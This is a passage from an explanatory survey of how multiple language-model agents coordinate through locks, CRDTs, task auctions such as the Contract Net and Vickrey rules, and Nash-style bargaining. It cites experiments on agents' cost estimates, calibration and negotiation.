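| Optimistic, restart on conflict | 63.7 s | yes | 0.93 |
| Notification and repair | 32.8 s | yes | 1.4 |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended in an acceptable state. Locks caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Agents tend to read widely before they act, so each held a read lock on something the other wanted to change, and neither could proceed until the system cancelled one agent's work. The optimistic method restarted an agent 0.95 times per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the agents in sequence. In the trial-copy case, the second agent had first surveyed the whole cluster, so every repair counted as a conflict and that agent lost about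 32 seconds of work.

The last row of the table is Lyu and colleagues' own method. When one agent changes something another has read, the system notifies the second agent, whose model decides whether the change matters to its plan. In the trial-copy case, the notified agent corrected a single field and kept everything else. Notices go in only one direction, set by a ranking fixed at the start, because otherwise two agents might correct each other forever. For example, if one must set *x* to half of *y* and the other must set *y* to half of *x*, every correction makes the other agent's value wrong. With the ranking, if both numbers start at 8, the first-ranked agent sets *x* to 4, the other sets *y* to 2, and they stop.

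This guarantee is weaker than a lock's because it depends on the model's judgement. In five of the hundred trials, the notified agent misjudged whether the change was relevant. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since Lyu and colleagues built every pair to contain a conflict. Agents that seldom touch the same things would lose much less to locks and restarts.

### Documents that merge by themselves

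A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, lets agents edit a shared document without waiting for one another, much as insects deposit pheromones. Each agent edits its own copy immediately and sends the edits to the others. The data type guarantees that copies which have received the same edits are identical, whatever order the edits arrived in. In a text document, each character has a permanent identifier, so an insertion keeps its place when other agents change the surrounding text. If two agents insert text at the same point, the document keeps both insertions. A field that can hold only one value needs a tie-breaking rule. Commonly, the write with the higher counter wins, and if the counters are equal, the write from the agent with the higher identifier wins.

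*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) used such a document to coordinate up to five agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An outlining agent wrote the skeleton of a small web application with placeholders marked TODO. Other agents claimed placeholders and filled them in while watching one another's edits appear, and an evaluator checked the result. The agents sent one another no direct messages. Pugachev ran six tasks 50 times in sequence and 50 times in parallel.

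| Task | In sequence | In parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +36% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39% | +189% |

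Parallel work was slower on the three tasks whose parts shared the most data, and on those tasks the agents also wrote far more code. Per character, parallel work was faster on five of the six tasks, though a user still has to wait for all the code. Pugachev concludes from the per-character speeds that the length of the code caused the slowdowns, rather than poor coordination, but the experiment can't rule out that poor coordination made the code longer. Each agent may have added its own checks because it couldn't rely on the others'.

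All the copies converged in every run, and no edit needed merging by hand. But when Pugachev inspected 60 runs, he found duplicate declarations and mismatched types in the merged programs. The paper gives the rate of such conflicts as 5 to 10% overall, but also as 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures can't all describe the same measure, so the frequency remains unknown.

The cause of these conflicts is clearer than their frequency. A CRDT tracks characters but has no information about what they do, so it would merge the shop's mismatched payment formats without reporting a conflict. *Position* gives an example in which one agent writes a program that calls a function named f_A while another agent renames the function to func_A. Because the edits are in different files, a textual merge finds no conflict, and the program fails when it starts.

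CodeCRDT's method of claiming tasks also shows how hard it is to rebuild an atomic take from copies that update with a delay. An agent writes its name beside a free placeholder, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If its name is still there, it starts work. Pugachev argues that at most one agent can succeed, but the argument assumes that all edits have arrived by the second reading. Suppose every edit takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, the median delay. Agent A writes its name at 0 milliseconds. Agent B still sees a free placeholder at 40 and writes its own name, which reaches A at 90. By then A has already checked, at 50, found its own name and started. B checks at 90 and, if the tie-break favours it, starts too. The wait must be at least twice the longest delay to rule this out. One edit in twenty took 200 milliseconds or more, so even a 400-millisecond wait would not be quite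 enough, though waiting a second or two would add little time to a task that takes a minute.

### Agreeing before an action that cannot be undone

Two agents that write the same tests waste some tokens, but if they refund the same customer, the shop loses money that merging their work can't recover. In Lyu and colleagues' system, each tool normally comes with instructions for reversing its effect. Emails and payments can't be reversed, so the system holds them until every agent earlier in the ranking has finished.

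*CoAct* (2026) bases its whole design on a similar distinction. Its agents can use tools that change nothing, such as a web search, without consulting anyone. They post short messages about findings relevant to a decision in a shared memory. They must decide together before taking any action that changes the shared environment or is visible outside it. In the shop, each agent could read the payment provider's documentation without asking, but switching off the old provider would need a joint decision. If the records agent had posted that 300 orders were still in the old system, the group would have a reason to wait. The agents therefore need to agree only on steps where a mistake could do serious damage, although this depends on someone classifying the tools correctly.

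Teams using CoAct did better on tasks in mathematics, web research, financial analysis and user assistance than a single agent, parallel agents that didn't communicate, or agents with unstructured communication. They also used fewer tokens on communication than teams that discussed freely. Adding agents didn't always improve performance, and neither did using a stronger underlying model.

### Eighty agents and one game

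Most of these experiments involve a handful of agents and last a few minutes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a much larger test, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents added work to the common version by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only once merged. Some groups received only a general instruction to form teams, others had prescribed roles, and others had one agent as chief executive, but these instructions made little difference.

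Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that were merged and how much the agents shared files. An agent's sharing score is the average proportion of each of its files that other agents wrote, weighted by the proportion it wrote itself. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 1.1, or about 0.23. An agent whose files contain no other agent's code scores 0.

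The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but seldom merged their work. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but the typical agent did so by keeping its files almost entirely to itself. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and relatively high file sharing, though its sharing was still low in absolute terms.

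Keeping to separate files is a reasonable way to avoid textual conflicts, but it would not have protected the trial copy in Lyu and colleagues' cluster, and it doesn't ensure that the interfaces between files match. A high merge rate doesn't establish that the parts worked together, and all the games were bad, with incomprehensible user interfaces and speeds unsuited to people. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games, so the test is better evidence of how the agents handled a repository than of whether better coordination would have produced a better game.

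Agents running the same model also chose the same names. In an early version of the test, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them decided to create a branch of the repository called "mvp-game-loop". A store with atomic claims would have given the name to one agent and made the other 17 choose different ones, but it would not have kept the 18 agents from choosing the same thing to build.

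### Worlds built to be shared

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave agents a store whose entries decay, unlike a repository, which keeps every version of every file. Groups of three agents ran for 100 cycles. Their only memory of earlier cycles was the store and their messages, which also decayed. The chance that a letter or digit was corrupted rose with the age of the entry, from about 3% after three cycles to 50% after ten. When it passed 95%, at about sixteen cycles, the system deleted the entry. Reading an entry did not preserve it, whereas an ant renews a trail just by walking on it. To keep an entry, an agent had to write its contents out again.

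The agents were told only to explore and play, and they developed three ways of managing the store. In four of the ten runs, they kept adding to a few long entries, and 38 to 52% of what they read was corrupt. In another four, they wrote fresh notes under names containing the cycle number and read them in the next cycle, which reduced the corruption to 5 to 18%. In the remaining two, they created hundreds of entries with descriptive names and often never opened them. The names stayed intact until their entries disappeared, so the list of names served as a memory.

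Names and phrases the agents invented stayed in use longer than any entry could survive, in some cases for nearly the whole run, so agents must have been copying them into new entries. Jones and Hauert call this "culture" and suggest that the decay of entries put pressure on the agents to maintain it. But they did no runs without decay, so the same names might have persisted even if entries had been permanent.

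Pal, Wang and Buehler's SwarmWorld (2026) has a more durable environment. Envisioning's glossary entry *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes hundreds of initially identical language-model agents that build lasting objects in a simulated space. Abrahamsson and colleagues explain that later agents use the devices left by earlier ones as blueprints to copy and refine. A finished device is thus a trace in the same sense as a termite's pellet, except that agents can study and improve it.

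Downes, who quotes the study's conclusions, reports that the researchers also ran the agents as unconnected individuals. Interaction helped most when success depended on building and maintaining a collection of technologies, and less when the gowas a single record-setting object. No agent had an assigned role, but some came to specialise in exploring, building or maintenance. The society also divided into lasting neighbourhoods joined by a few well-connected agents.

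## Assigning tasks by announcement and bid

A shared task list gives each task to the first agent that claims it, even if another agent could do it better or with fewer resources. An auction lets a team compare the candidates before anyone starts. The best-known auction design for software agents is the Contract Net. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, demonstrated it on a simulated network of sensors and processors that mapped road traffic. The agent with a task to assign is its manager, and the agent that carries it out is its contractor. An agent can manage one task and be the contractor for another at the same time.

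### One contract, message by message

Suppose the shop's gateway agent needs another agent to write the currency tests. It sends the others an announcement containing a short description of the task, an eligibility specification, a bid specification and a deadline. The eligibility specification lists what a bidder must have, such as access to the provider's test account, so ineligible agents don't reply. The bid specification lists what a bid should contain, perhaps the time needed and any related work already done, so bidders can keep their bids short.

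Each agent ranks the announcements it receives and, when idle, may bid on the top one. Bids in Smith's system can contain information other than a price. In the traffic network, each sensor chose to bid to the nearest manager and sent its position and type. The manager then picked a set of sensors that covered its area, so both sides influenced the match.

The manager can award the contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. The award message contains the details the contractor needs to begin. The contractor sends a final report with the result, and interim reports if the manager wants them. If the contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again.

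A contractor can also divide its task and announce the parts. If the refunds agent wins the contract for the currency tests and awards the yen tests to the records agent, it becomes the records agent's manager while remaining the gateway agent's contractor. A hierarchy therefore forms around each task, whereas an orchestrator always assigns work from the top.

With *m* possible contractors, one task takes *m* announcements, up to *m* bids, one award and one final report. The total is up to 2*m* + 2 messages, which is 8 for three possible contractors and 200 for 99. If a single broadcast reaches everyone, the total falls to *m* + 3. Notifying the losing bidders would add up to *m* − 1 messages, and Smith left this out to save traffic. An agent may have several bids outstanding and all of them are binding, so it can win more than one task and have to queue them.

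If no agent bids, the manager can't tell whether all of them are busy or none can do the task. Smith therefore lets the manager ask for immediate replies of "busy", "ineligible" or "low ranking". It can then relax its conditions if every reply is "ineligible", or try again later if every reply is "busy". If the manager already knows the right agent, it can skip the auction and send the award directly, which takes three messages (the award, the acceptance and the report).

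Smith thought the protocol best suited to problems that divide into large, fairly independent subtasks. The currency tests fit that description, but the payment format doesn't, because if one agent were awarded the checkout page and another the gateway code, they would still have to agree on the interface between them.

### When sensible awards make a bad plan

Awarding each task to the cheapest bidder can produce an expensive plan. Suppose two agents can take one task each, at these costs:

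| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 2 | 3 |
| **Agent 2** | 3 | 9 |

The manager announces task A first, and agent 1 wins it with a bid of 2. Only agent 2 is left for task B, and it bids 9, so the total is 11. Giving A to agent 2 and B to agent 1 would have brought the total to 6. The manager saved 1 on task A but used up the only agent that would have bid low on B. Announcing B first would have given the better result, but the manager couldn't know that before seeing the bids.

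Collecting all four prices before awarding anything would be enough in this example, but not when the cost of one task depends on which others the agent has. Two deliveries to the same village cost little more than one, so a driver would want to offer a price for the pair. In a combinatorial auction, agents bid on such bundles, and the manager picks the cheapest set of bids that covers every task once. This is difficult because 10 tasks can form 1,023 bundles, and 20 tasks can form more than a million. Bidders have to price the bundles that matter, and choosing the best combination of bids is also computationally hard.

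Another remedy is to let agents trade tasks after the first assignment. Sandholm (1993) built a system in which five dispatch centres, belonging to two companies in Finland, traded truck deliveries. The marginal cost of a set of deliveries is the difference between the cost of a centre's routes with them and without them. If one centre's routes cost 500 with a delivery and 440 without it, the centre will pay up to 60 for another centre to take it. If the delivery would raise the other centre's costs from 300 to 335, that centre will take it for 35 or more. The trade saves 25 in total. In Sandholm's experiment the price was halfway between the two figures, here 47.50, so each centre gains 12.50.

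Sandholm reports considerable savings on a week of real deliveries. But trading can stop too early. Suppose one centre's truck makes a 100 km detour to serve two customers in the same village. Dropping only one customer saves the centre almost nothing, so it would pay very little to hand over that delivery. No other centre will accept so little, although both centres would be glad to trade the two deliveries together. Sandholm therefore grouped some deliveries before announcing them.

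Grouping tasks would not fix the plan that cost 11, because the agents need to swap tasks. Agent 1 has task A and agent 2 has task B, and neither has room for the other's task until it gives up its own. Agent 2 would save 6 from the swap and agent 1 would lose 1, so both would benefit if agent 2 paid agent 1 anything between 1 and 6. But contracts in Sandholm's system move tasks in only one direction, and every step has to leave a workable plan, so these two agents could not make the swap.

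When a centre bids on several contracts at once, its marginal cost for each depends on which of its other bids win. The centres calculated their prices as if none of their other bids would win, so they sometimes had to honour contracts that lost money. Other contracts partly made up for these losses. Sandholm also restored the messages to losing bidders, which let a centre stop taking failed bids into account.

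### Why a bidder might misstate its cost

Agents that share an owner and a goal have no reason to lie about their costs, but competing companies do, and halfway pricing rewards them for overstating theirs. In the example above, the bidder's true cost is 35. If it bids 55 instead, the price rises from 47.50 to 57.50 and its gain from 12.50 to 22.50, as long as nobody else bids less. Paying winners exactly what they bid is no better, since an honest bidder would then gain nothing.

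In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a rule that removes this incentive. The lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. Suppose three agents have costs of 35, 42 and 50. If all bid their true costs, the first wins, receives 42 and gains 7. Bidding 40 would not raise its payment, and bidding 45 would lose it the contract. If the second agent bid 30 to win, it would receive 35 for work that costs it 42. An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not how much it receives, so it can't do better than bidding its true cost, whatever the others do.

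This argument assumes that each bidder knows its own cost and that the others' information wouldn't change its estimate. Suppose instead that cleaning up some old code would cost any of the agents 45, but they estimate 35, 42 and 58. The agent with the lowest estimate wins, receives 42 and loses 3. The winner tends to be whoever underestimated the cost the most, which auction theorists call the winner's curse.

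The rule also depends on bidders not colluding. If the agent with a cost of 42 agrees not to bid, the winner receives 50 instead of 42, and the two can share the extra 8. A dishonest manager could lower the payment by inventing a bid of 36.

Finally, the argument holds only when a single task is auctioned on its own. In the example with tasks A and B, suppose the manager will pay up to 10 for each. If both agents bid honestly on A, agent 1 wins it, receives 3 and gains 1. If agent 1 loses A on purpose, it is the only bidder left for B and can collect 10 for work that costs it 3. An extension called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism makes honest bidding the best strategy for bundles of tasks too, but the manager has to find the best assignment once with all the bidders and once more without each winner in turn.

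### What message standards settle

An auction among agents from different companies needs a common message format. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) traces such standards back to KQML, a language from the early 1990s. KQML labels each message with what the sender is doing, such as asking or telling, separately from the content. Its successor, the Agent Communication Language of the standards body FIPA, gave messages formal fields for the sender, receiver and content. FIPA also standardised a version of the Contract Net, with message types for requesting, making, accepting and rejecting proposals.

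Google's Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, does a similar job for today's agents. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its web address and how callers must prove who they are. If the payment provider ran such an agent, the shop's refunds agent could read its card and send it a task. The task would then move through standard states, which might be "working", then "input required" while the provider's agent waits to learn the currency, and finally "completed", with a receipt attached. Sander and colleagues compared nine current protocols and found that all the agent-to-agent ones carry both free text and structured data and track session state. Few let agents find one another without a central directory.

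These standards settle format, discovery and identity, but a card contains only what its publisher claims about the agent. Agents can also exchange valid messages without reaching agreement, as with the two payment formats. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, in which two agents keep handing a task back and forth, each waiting for the other to confirm. A team could run a Contract Net over A2A, but it would still have to decide what the bids should contain and how to compare them, which Smith considered the difficult part.

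### Adding "what if" to a decision

In the Ripple Effect Protocol, each agent sends its decision along with sensitivities, which describe how that decision would change if conditions did. A wholesaler might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. In the example of tasks A and B, agent 1 could bid 2 for A and also give the manager the information it needed, that agent 1 could do B for 3.

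In each round, every agent receives its neighbours' decisions and sensitivities, then makes its own decision. The protocol uses either a numerical rule or a language model to combine the neighbours' sensitivities into a few coordination variables, such as a target inventory, which guide the next round. If the whole group must settle on one proposal, the protocol takes the median.

Chopra and colleagues compared agents using this protocol with agents that exchanged decisions and free-form reasons. In the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain in which small changes in demand tend to cause large swings in orders, the protocol cut total cost from $7,300 to $4,251. After a jump in demand, orders settled within three or four rounds with the protocol and took more than ten without it. When 20 agents had to agree on a time and price for a film, 70 to 75% reached agreement with the protocol, compared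 with at most 35% without it. In a fishing game with 12 competing companies, the protocol made the fish population 28.9% healthier and raised a sustainability index by 25.2%, but it only delayed the depletion of the stock by overfishing.

The paper's headline improvement of 41 to 100% leaves out the smaller gains in the fishing game. Each result comes from three to five trials with Claude 3 Haiku. That is a small model from early 2024, and stronger models might need less help. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the sensitivities, because agents using the protocol also had shared variables that a fixed procedure updated every round. Those variables might have helped even if the messages had been less informative. Chopra and colleagues assume that agents are honest, and nothing in the protocol stops a company from misstating its sensitivities, as it might misstate its costs.

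### Can language models price their own work?

Even an honest agent needs to know its own costs and abilities to bid accurately. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on eight models to inspect 500 programming tasks and predict how many tokens they would use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never above 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. If predicted and actual use followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.39 would put two tasks in the right order only 63% of the time. Some of the error is unavoidable because an agent's token use varies between runs of the same task. On average, the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many.

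Preparing a bid also uses tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 0.32 times as many tokens on its prediction as on the task, so three such bidders would together use nearly as many as the task. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on their predictions as on the task. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many, which would make an auction practical.

In a newer study, *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4's own estimates of token use were almost as accurate as those of a separate program trained on records of earlier runs. Before work began on the same kind of programming task, the model's average error was 152,000 tokens and the program's was 144,000. The agents were much worse than the program at judging the uncertainty of their estimates. On tasks that the researchers ran repeatedly, the agents' ranges should have contained the actual token use 90% of the time but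 did so 52.7% of the time, compared with 82% for the program's ranges.

Misjudging an agent's ability can do more harm than misjudging its cost. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) describes each bidder by its cost *c* and its probability of success *p*. If a completed task is worth *V*, a bidder's expected contribution is *pV* − *c*, so a cheap agent that usually fails can be a bad choice. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how well three models predict *p*. Each model read the description and code of 100 difficult programming tasks and estimated its chance of success before an agent running on the same model tried them. The last two columns below show what an auction would calculate from the average results if each task were worth 100 and cost 20.

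| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Contribution it would claim | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 79 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 50 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 44 | 7 |

Gemini 3 Pro would win nearly every contract, although it succeeded least often. A manager could correct for each model's average overconfidence, but that wouldn't show which tasks a model will fail. In pairs of one task a model solved and one it failed, the model gave the solved task the higher estimate 53 to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

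Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, came closer to a real market by offering models nine programming contracts in sequence. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose them so that a model could complete about half. All the models were overconfident, though their choices were reasonable given their estimates. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their losses to decline more contracts, and their profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. The improvement came mostly from greater caution, as the models became only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete.

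These studies mostly cover programming, and none of them had agents bid against one another. Their success estimates also come from models that newer ones have surpassed. Still, they give designers good reason not to rely on bids alone, and several recent auctions include other checks. *Agora* (2026) corrects agents' success estimates with a trained calibrator before awarding tasks, and can update the correction from new results. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents submit a plan instead of a price. The system estimates the cost from the plan, and a jury of all the agents, including the bidder, helps judge its value. The error-aware auction settles payment only after evaluating the result, which discourages deliberate exaggeration but doesn't help an agent that honestly misjudges itself.

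In *IEMAS* (2026), the platform predicts each agent's cost, speed and performance. Past records should help with this, because Bai and colleagues found that the same models tended to be expensive on both easy and hard tasks. The platform also considers how much of a task's material an agent has already processed, since reusing it is cheaper. A manager with good records needs bids mainly for what the records can't show, such as whether an agent is free and what is in its context now.

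## Bargaining when agents want different things

An auction needs someone to announce a task and choose a winner. When two agents each need the other's consent, nobody has that role, so they have to bargain. If both have the same owner, the owner can order one of them to give way, but a company can't give orders to another company's agent. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) imagine representatives of several companies meeting to choose the rules by which their programs will later negotiate. Every agent must gain by following the rules, because nobody can impose them afterwards.

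Suppose the payment provider has its own agent, which must agree with the shop's gateway agent on how many weeks of testing to do before the switch. The shop wants a long test, and the provider wants its fees to start soon. If they can't agree, the shop keeps its old provider. The table gives each side's utility, a number for how much it values an outcome, with no deal set at zero. Neither side can pay the other to give way.

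| Weeks of testing | Shop's utility | Provider's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

### Nash's solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes such a situation by the pairs of utilities the two sides can reach by agreement and the utility each gets without one. The reachable pairs include expected utilities from lotteries between deals. If the agents toss a coin between five weeks and three, the shop's expected utility is 8.5 and the provider's is 4. Changing the odds lets them reach any point on the line between the two deals.

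Nash sets conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. The agents shouldn't settle on a deal if another would be better for both. If the situation looks the same from either side, they should gain equally. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the result, so agents who would agree on three weeks should still agree on three after the provider rules out five. The units of utility shouldn't matter either, because doubling all of one agent's utilities doesn't change its preferences.

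The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of utilities. Here that deal is three weeks, with 7 × 6 = 42. Choosing the largest sum would break the condition about units, because doubling the provider's numbers would change the choice from three weeks (7 + 12 = 19) to two (4 + 16 = 20). The largest product would still be at three weeks.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the deal with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No reachable pair can then add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a pair would raise the product above 1. We can then add imaginary options until the set is symmetric between the agents, still with no sum above 2. In this larger set, the conditions of equal gains and no waste leave only (1, 1). That deal was already in the original set, so removing the imaginary options can't change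 the choice.

What each side would get without a deal affects the result as much as the deals themselves. If a rival provider makes the shop an offer worth 5, the shop's gains from five, four and three weeks shrink to 5, 4 and 2. A test shorter than three weeks would leave the shop worse off than the rival's offer. The products of the two sides' gains become 10, 16 and 12, so the agreement moves to four weeks, where the product is largest.

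Nash's own example has two people, Bill and Jack, who barter nine objects. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, their total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 14 × 4 = 56. If the utilities were dollars, they could get the larger total by having Bill keep the ball and pay Jack $5, and each would gain $9.

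### Alternating offers

Nash's solution identifies an agreement without describing how the agents reach it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a process in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum. The agent who receives a proposal either accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both agents prefer to receive money sooner, so a dollar in the next round is worth δ₁ dollars now to agent 1 and δ₂ dollars to agent 2, where both discount factors are below 1.

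Let *x* be the share agent 1 keeps when it proposes, and *y* the share agent 2 keeps when it proposes. Agent 2 can get *y* by waiting one round, which is worth δ₂*y* now, so agent 1 offers exactly that and keeps *x* = 1 − δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − δ₁*x*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first mover gets 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. With 0.99 it gets 0.503, so agents that can exchange offers in seconds, and lose little by doing so, gain almost nothing by going first. Patience matters more. If agent 1 moves first with a discount factor of 0.8 and agent 2 has 0.9, agent 1 gets only 0.36. In every case the agents agree in the first round, because each can work out what it would get by waiting.

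### Conceding step by step

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, gave software agents a procedure closer to ordinary haggling. In this monotonic concession protocol, both agents make proposals at the same time. In every later round, each agent either repeats its proposal or makes one that the other prefers. They reach a deal as soon as one agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own. If both repeat their proposals in the same round, the negotiation fails. Agents can't withdraw a concession and the list of deals is finite, so the process always ends.

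The protocol leaves each agent to decide when to concede. Zlotkin and Rosenschein used a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen. Each agent calculates the share of its own utility that it would lose by accepting the other's offer:

(utility of own offer − utility of the other's offer) / utility of own offer

The agent with the smaller share concedes, by just enough to make the other concede next. If the shares are equal, both concede. The share also measures how much risk an agent should accept. Suppose the shop is asking for a deal worth 10 and could accept one worth 1. Its share is 0.9, so it should hold out unless the provider is more than 90% likely to stand firm.

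| Round | Shop offers | Provider offers | Shop's share | Provider's share | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 weeks | 1 week | 0.90 | 0.78 | provider |
| 2 | 5 weeks | 2 weeks | 0.60 | 0.75 | shop |
| 3 | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 0.56 | 0.50 | provider |
| 4 | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 0.22 | 0.33 | shop |
| 5 | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | | | agreement |

In the first round, the shop would lose 9 of its 10 by accepting one week, and the provider would lose 7 of its 9 by accepting five. The provider would lose the smaller share, so it moves to two weeks. The shop would now lose less by accepting the provider's offer, and it becomes the shop's turn to concede.

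The agents finish at Nash's solution because of how the rule decides who concedes. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) explains that comparing the two shares is equivalent to comparing the products of the agents' utilities for the two offers. The agent whose offer has the lower product concedes. In the first round, the provider's offer has a product of 9 and the shop's has 20, so the provider concedes. The agents stop when they reach the largest product available.

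The rule has a weakness at the last step, when the shares are equal and one more concession would settle the deal. Both agents should concede, but each would do better by standing firm while the other concedes. If both stand firm, they lose the deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein have the agents choose at random at that point, with probabilities that give neither a reason to deviate, though sometimes both will still refuse. Endriss describes a simpler protocol without this problem, in which each agent makes one proposal and the proposal with the higher product wins.

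With three agents, it isn't clear what counts as a concession, and Endriss compares seven definitions. If a new proposal only has to be better for one opponent than the previous proposal, an agent could alternate forever between two proposals that each favour a different opponent.

### When each side knows only its own value

All these calculations require each agent to know the other's utilities. If it has to ask, the other may lie. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, two postmen share a circular route of 8 metres. The first has letters for a near address and a far one, and the second has a letter for one far address. Each would walk 8 metres if he worked alone. If both are honest, they toss a coin, the loser delivers everything, and each saves 4 metres on average. If the first postman hides the letter for the near address, the only acceptable deal is for the second to deliver all the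 declared letters. The first then walks 2 metres to deliver the hidden letter and saves 6.

Changing the rules can make this lie unprofitable. If the postmen may also bargain over the odds of the coin, the liar appears to have less to gain from a deal and has to accept a ⅜ chance of making the full trip. The liar's average saving falls to 3.75 metres, which is less than it would have been without the lie.

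No change of rules removes the problem in general. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller and a buyer who negotiate over one object. Each knows only its own value for the object, and the ranges of possible values overlap. They proved that no trading rule can meet all four of these requirements:

- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then;
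- each side does best by reporting its value honestly if the other does;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider has to add money.

The theorem also covers haggling in which nobody reports a value. If both sides follow strategies that neither would gain by changing, a broker could ask for their values in private, carry out those strategies for them and reach the same outcome. Neither would have a reason to lie to the broker. So adding more rounds or using more persuasive agents can't get around the theorem.

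Applying Vickrey's auction rule to a two-sided trade requires an outside subsidy. The buyer pays the seller's reported value and the seller receives the buyer's, so neither can improve its price by lying. If the seller values the object at $40 and the buyer at $60, the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $60, and someone else must supply the $20 difference. If both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the subsidy averages $16.67 per negotiation, which equals the whole expected gain from trade.

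Without a subsidy, the best possible rule in this case allows a trade only if the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does. A simple way to achieve this is for both sides to name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, trade halfway between. Each side adjusts its price in its own favour, so the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus $25 and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus $8.33. If the object is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the seller asks $51.67, the buyer offers $48.33, and they miss a trade that would have gained them $20 in total. Overall, they make 56% of the worthwhile trades but collect 84% of the possible gains, because the trades they miss are the least valuable.

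The limit doesn't apply if the ranges of the seller's and buyer's possible values don't overlap. If the seller's value is always below $50 and the buyer's is always above it, a fixed price of $50 works. An owner whose agents trade with each other can also avoid the limit by requiring them to trade even when one of them loses by it.

### How well language models negotiate

Language-model agents nearly always reach a deal, but they take a long time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared them with a theoretical benchmark for rational negotiators with private information about a supply contract.

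| | Language-model agents | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that reached a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Possible gains achieved, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Possible gains achieved, after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

In that setting, most of the agents' losses came from waiting. A company whose agents pay little for extra rounds would lose much less.

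Models also have trouble using what they know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents information about their counterpart's preferences in negotiations over several issues. The agents represented those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. They often offered what the other side wanted without asking for something they valued in return. Opening offers influenced the final terms more than the agents' priorities did. In the shop example, this suggests the provider could gain by opening with an extreme demand, even against an agent that knew how little a later switch would cost the provider.

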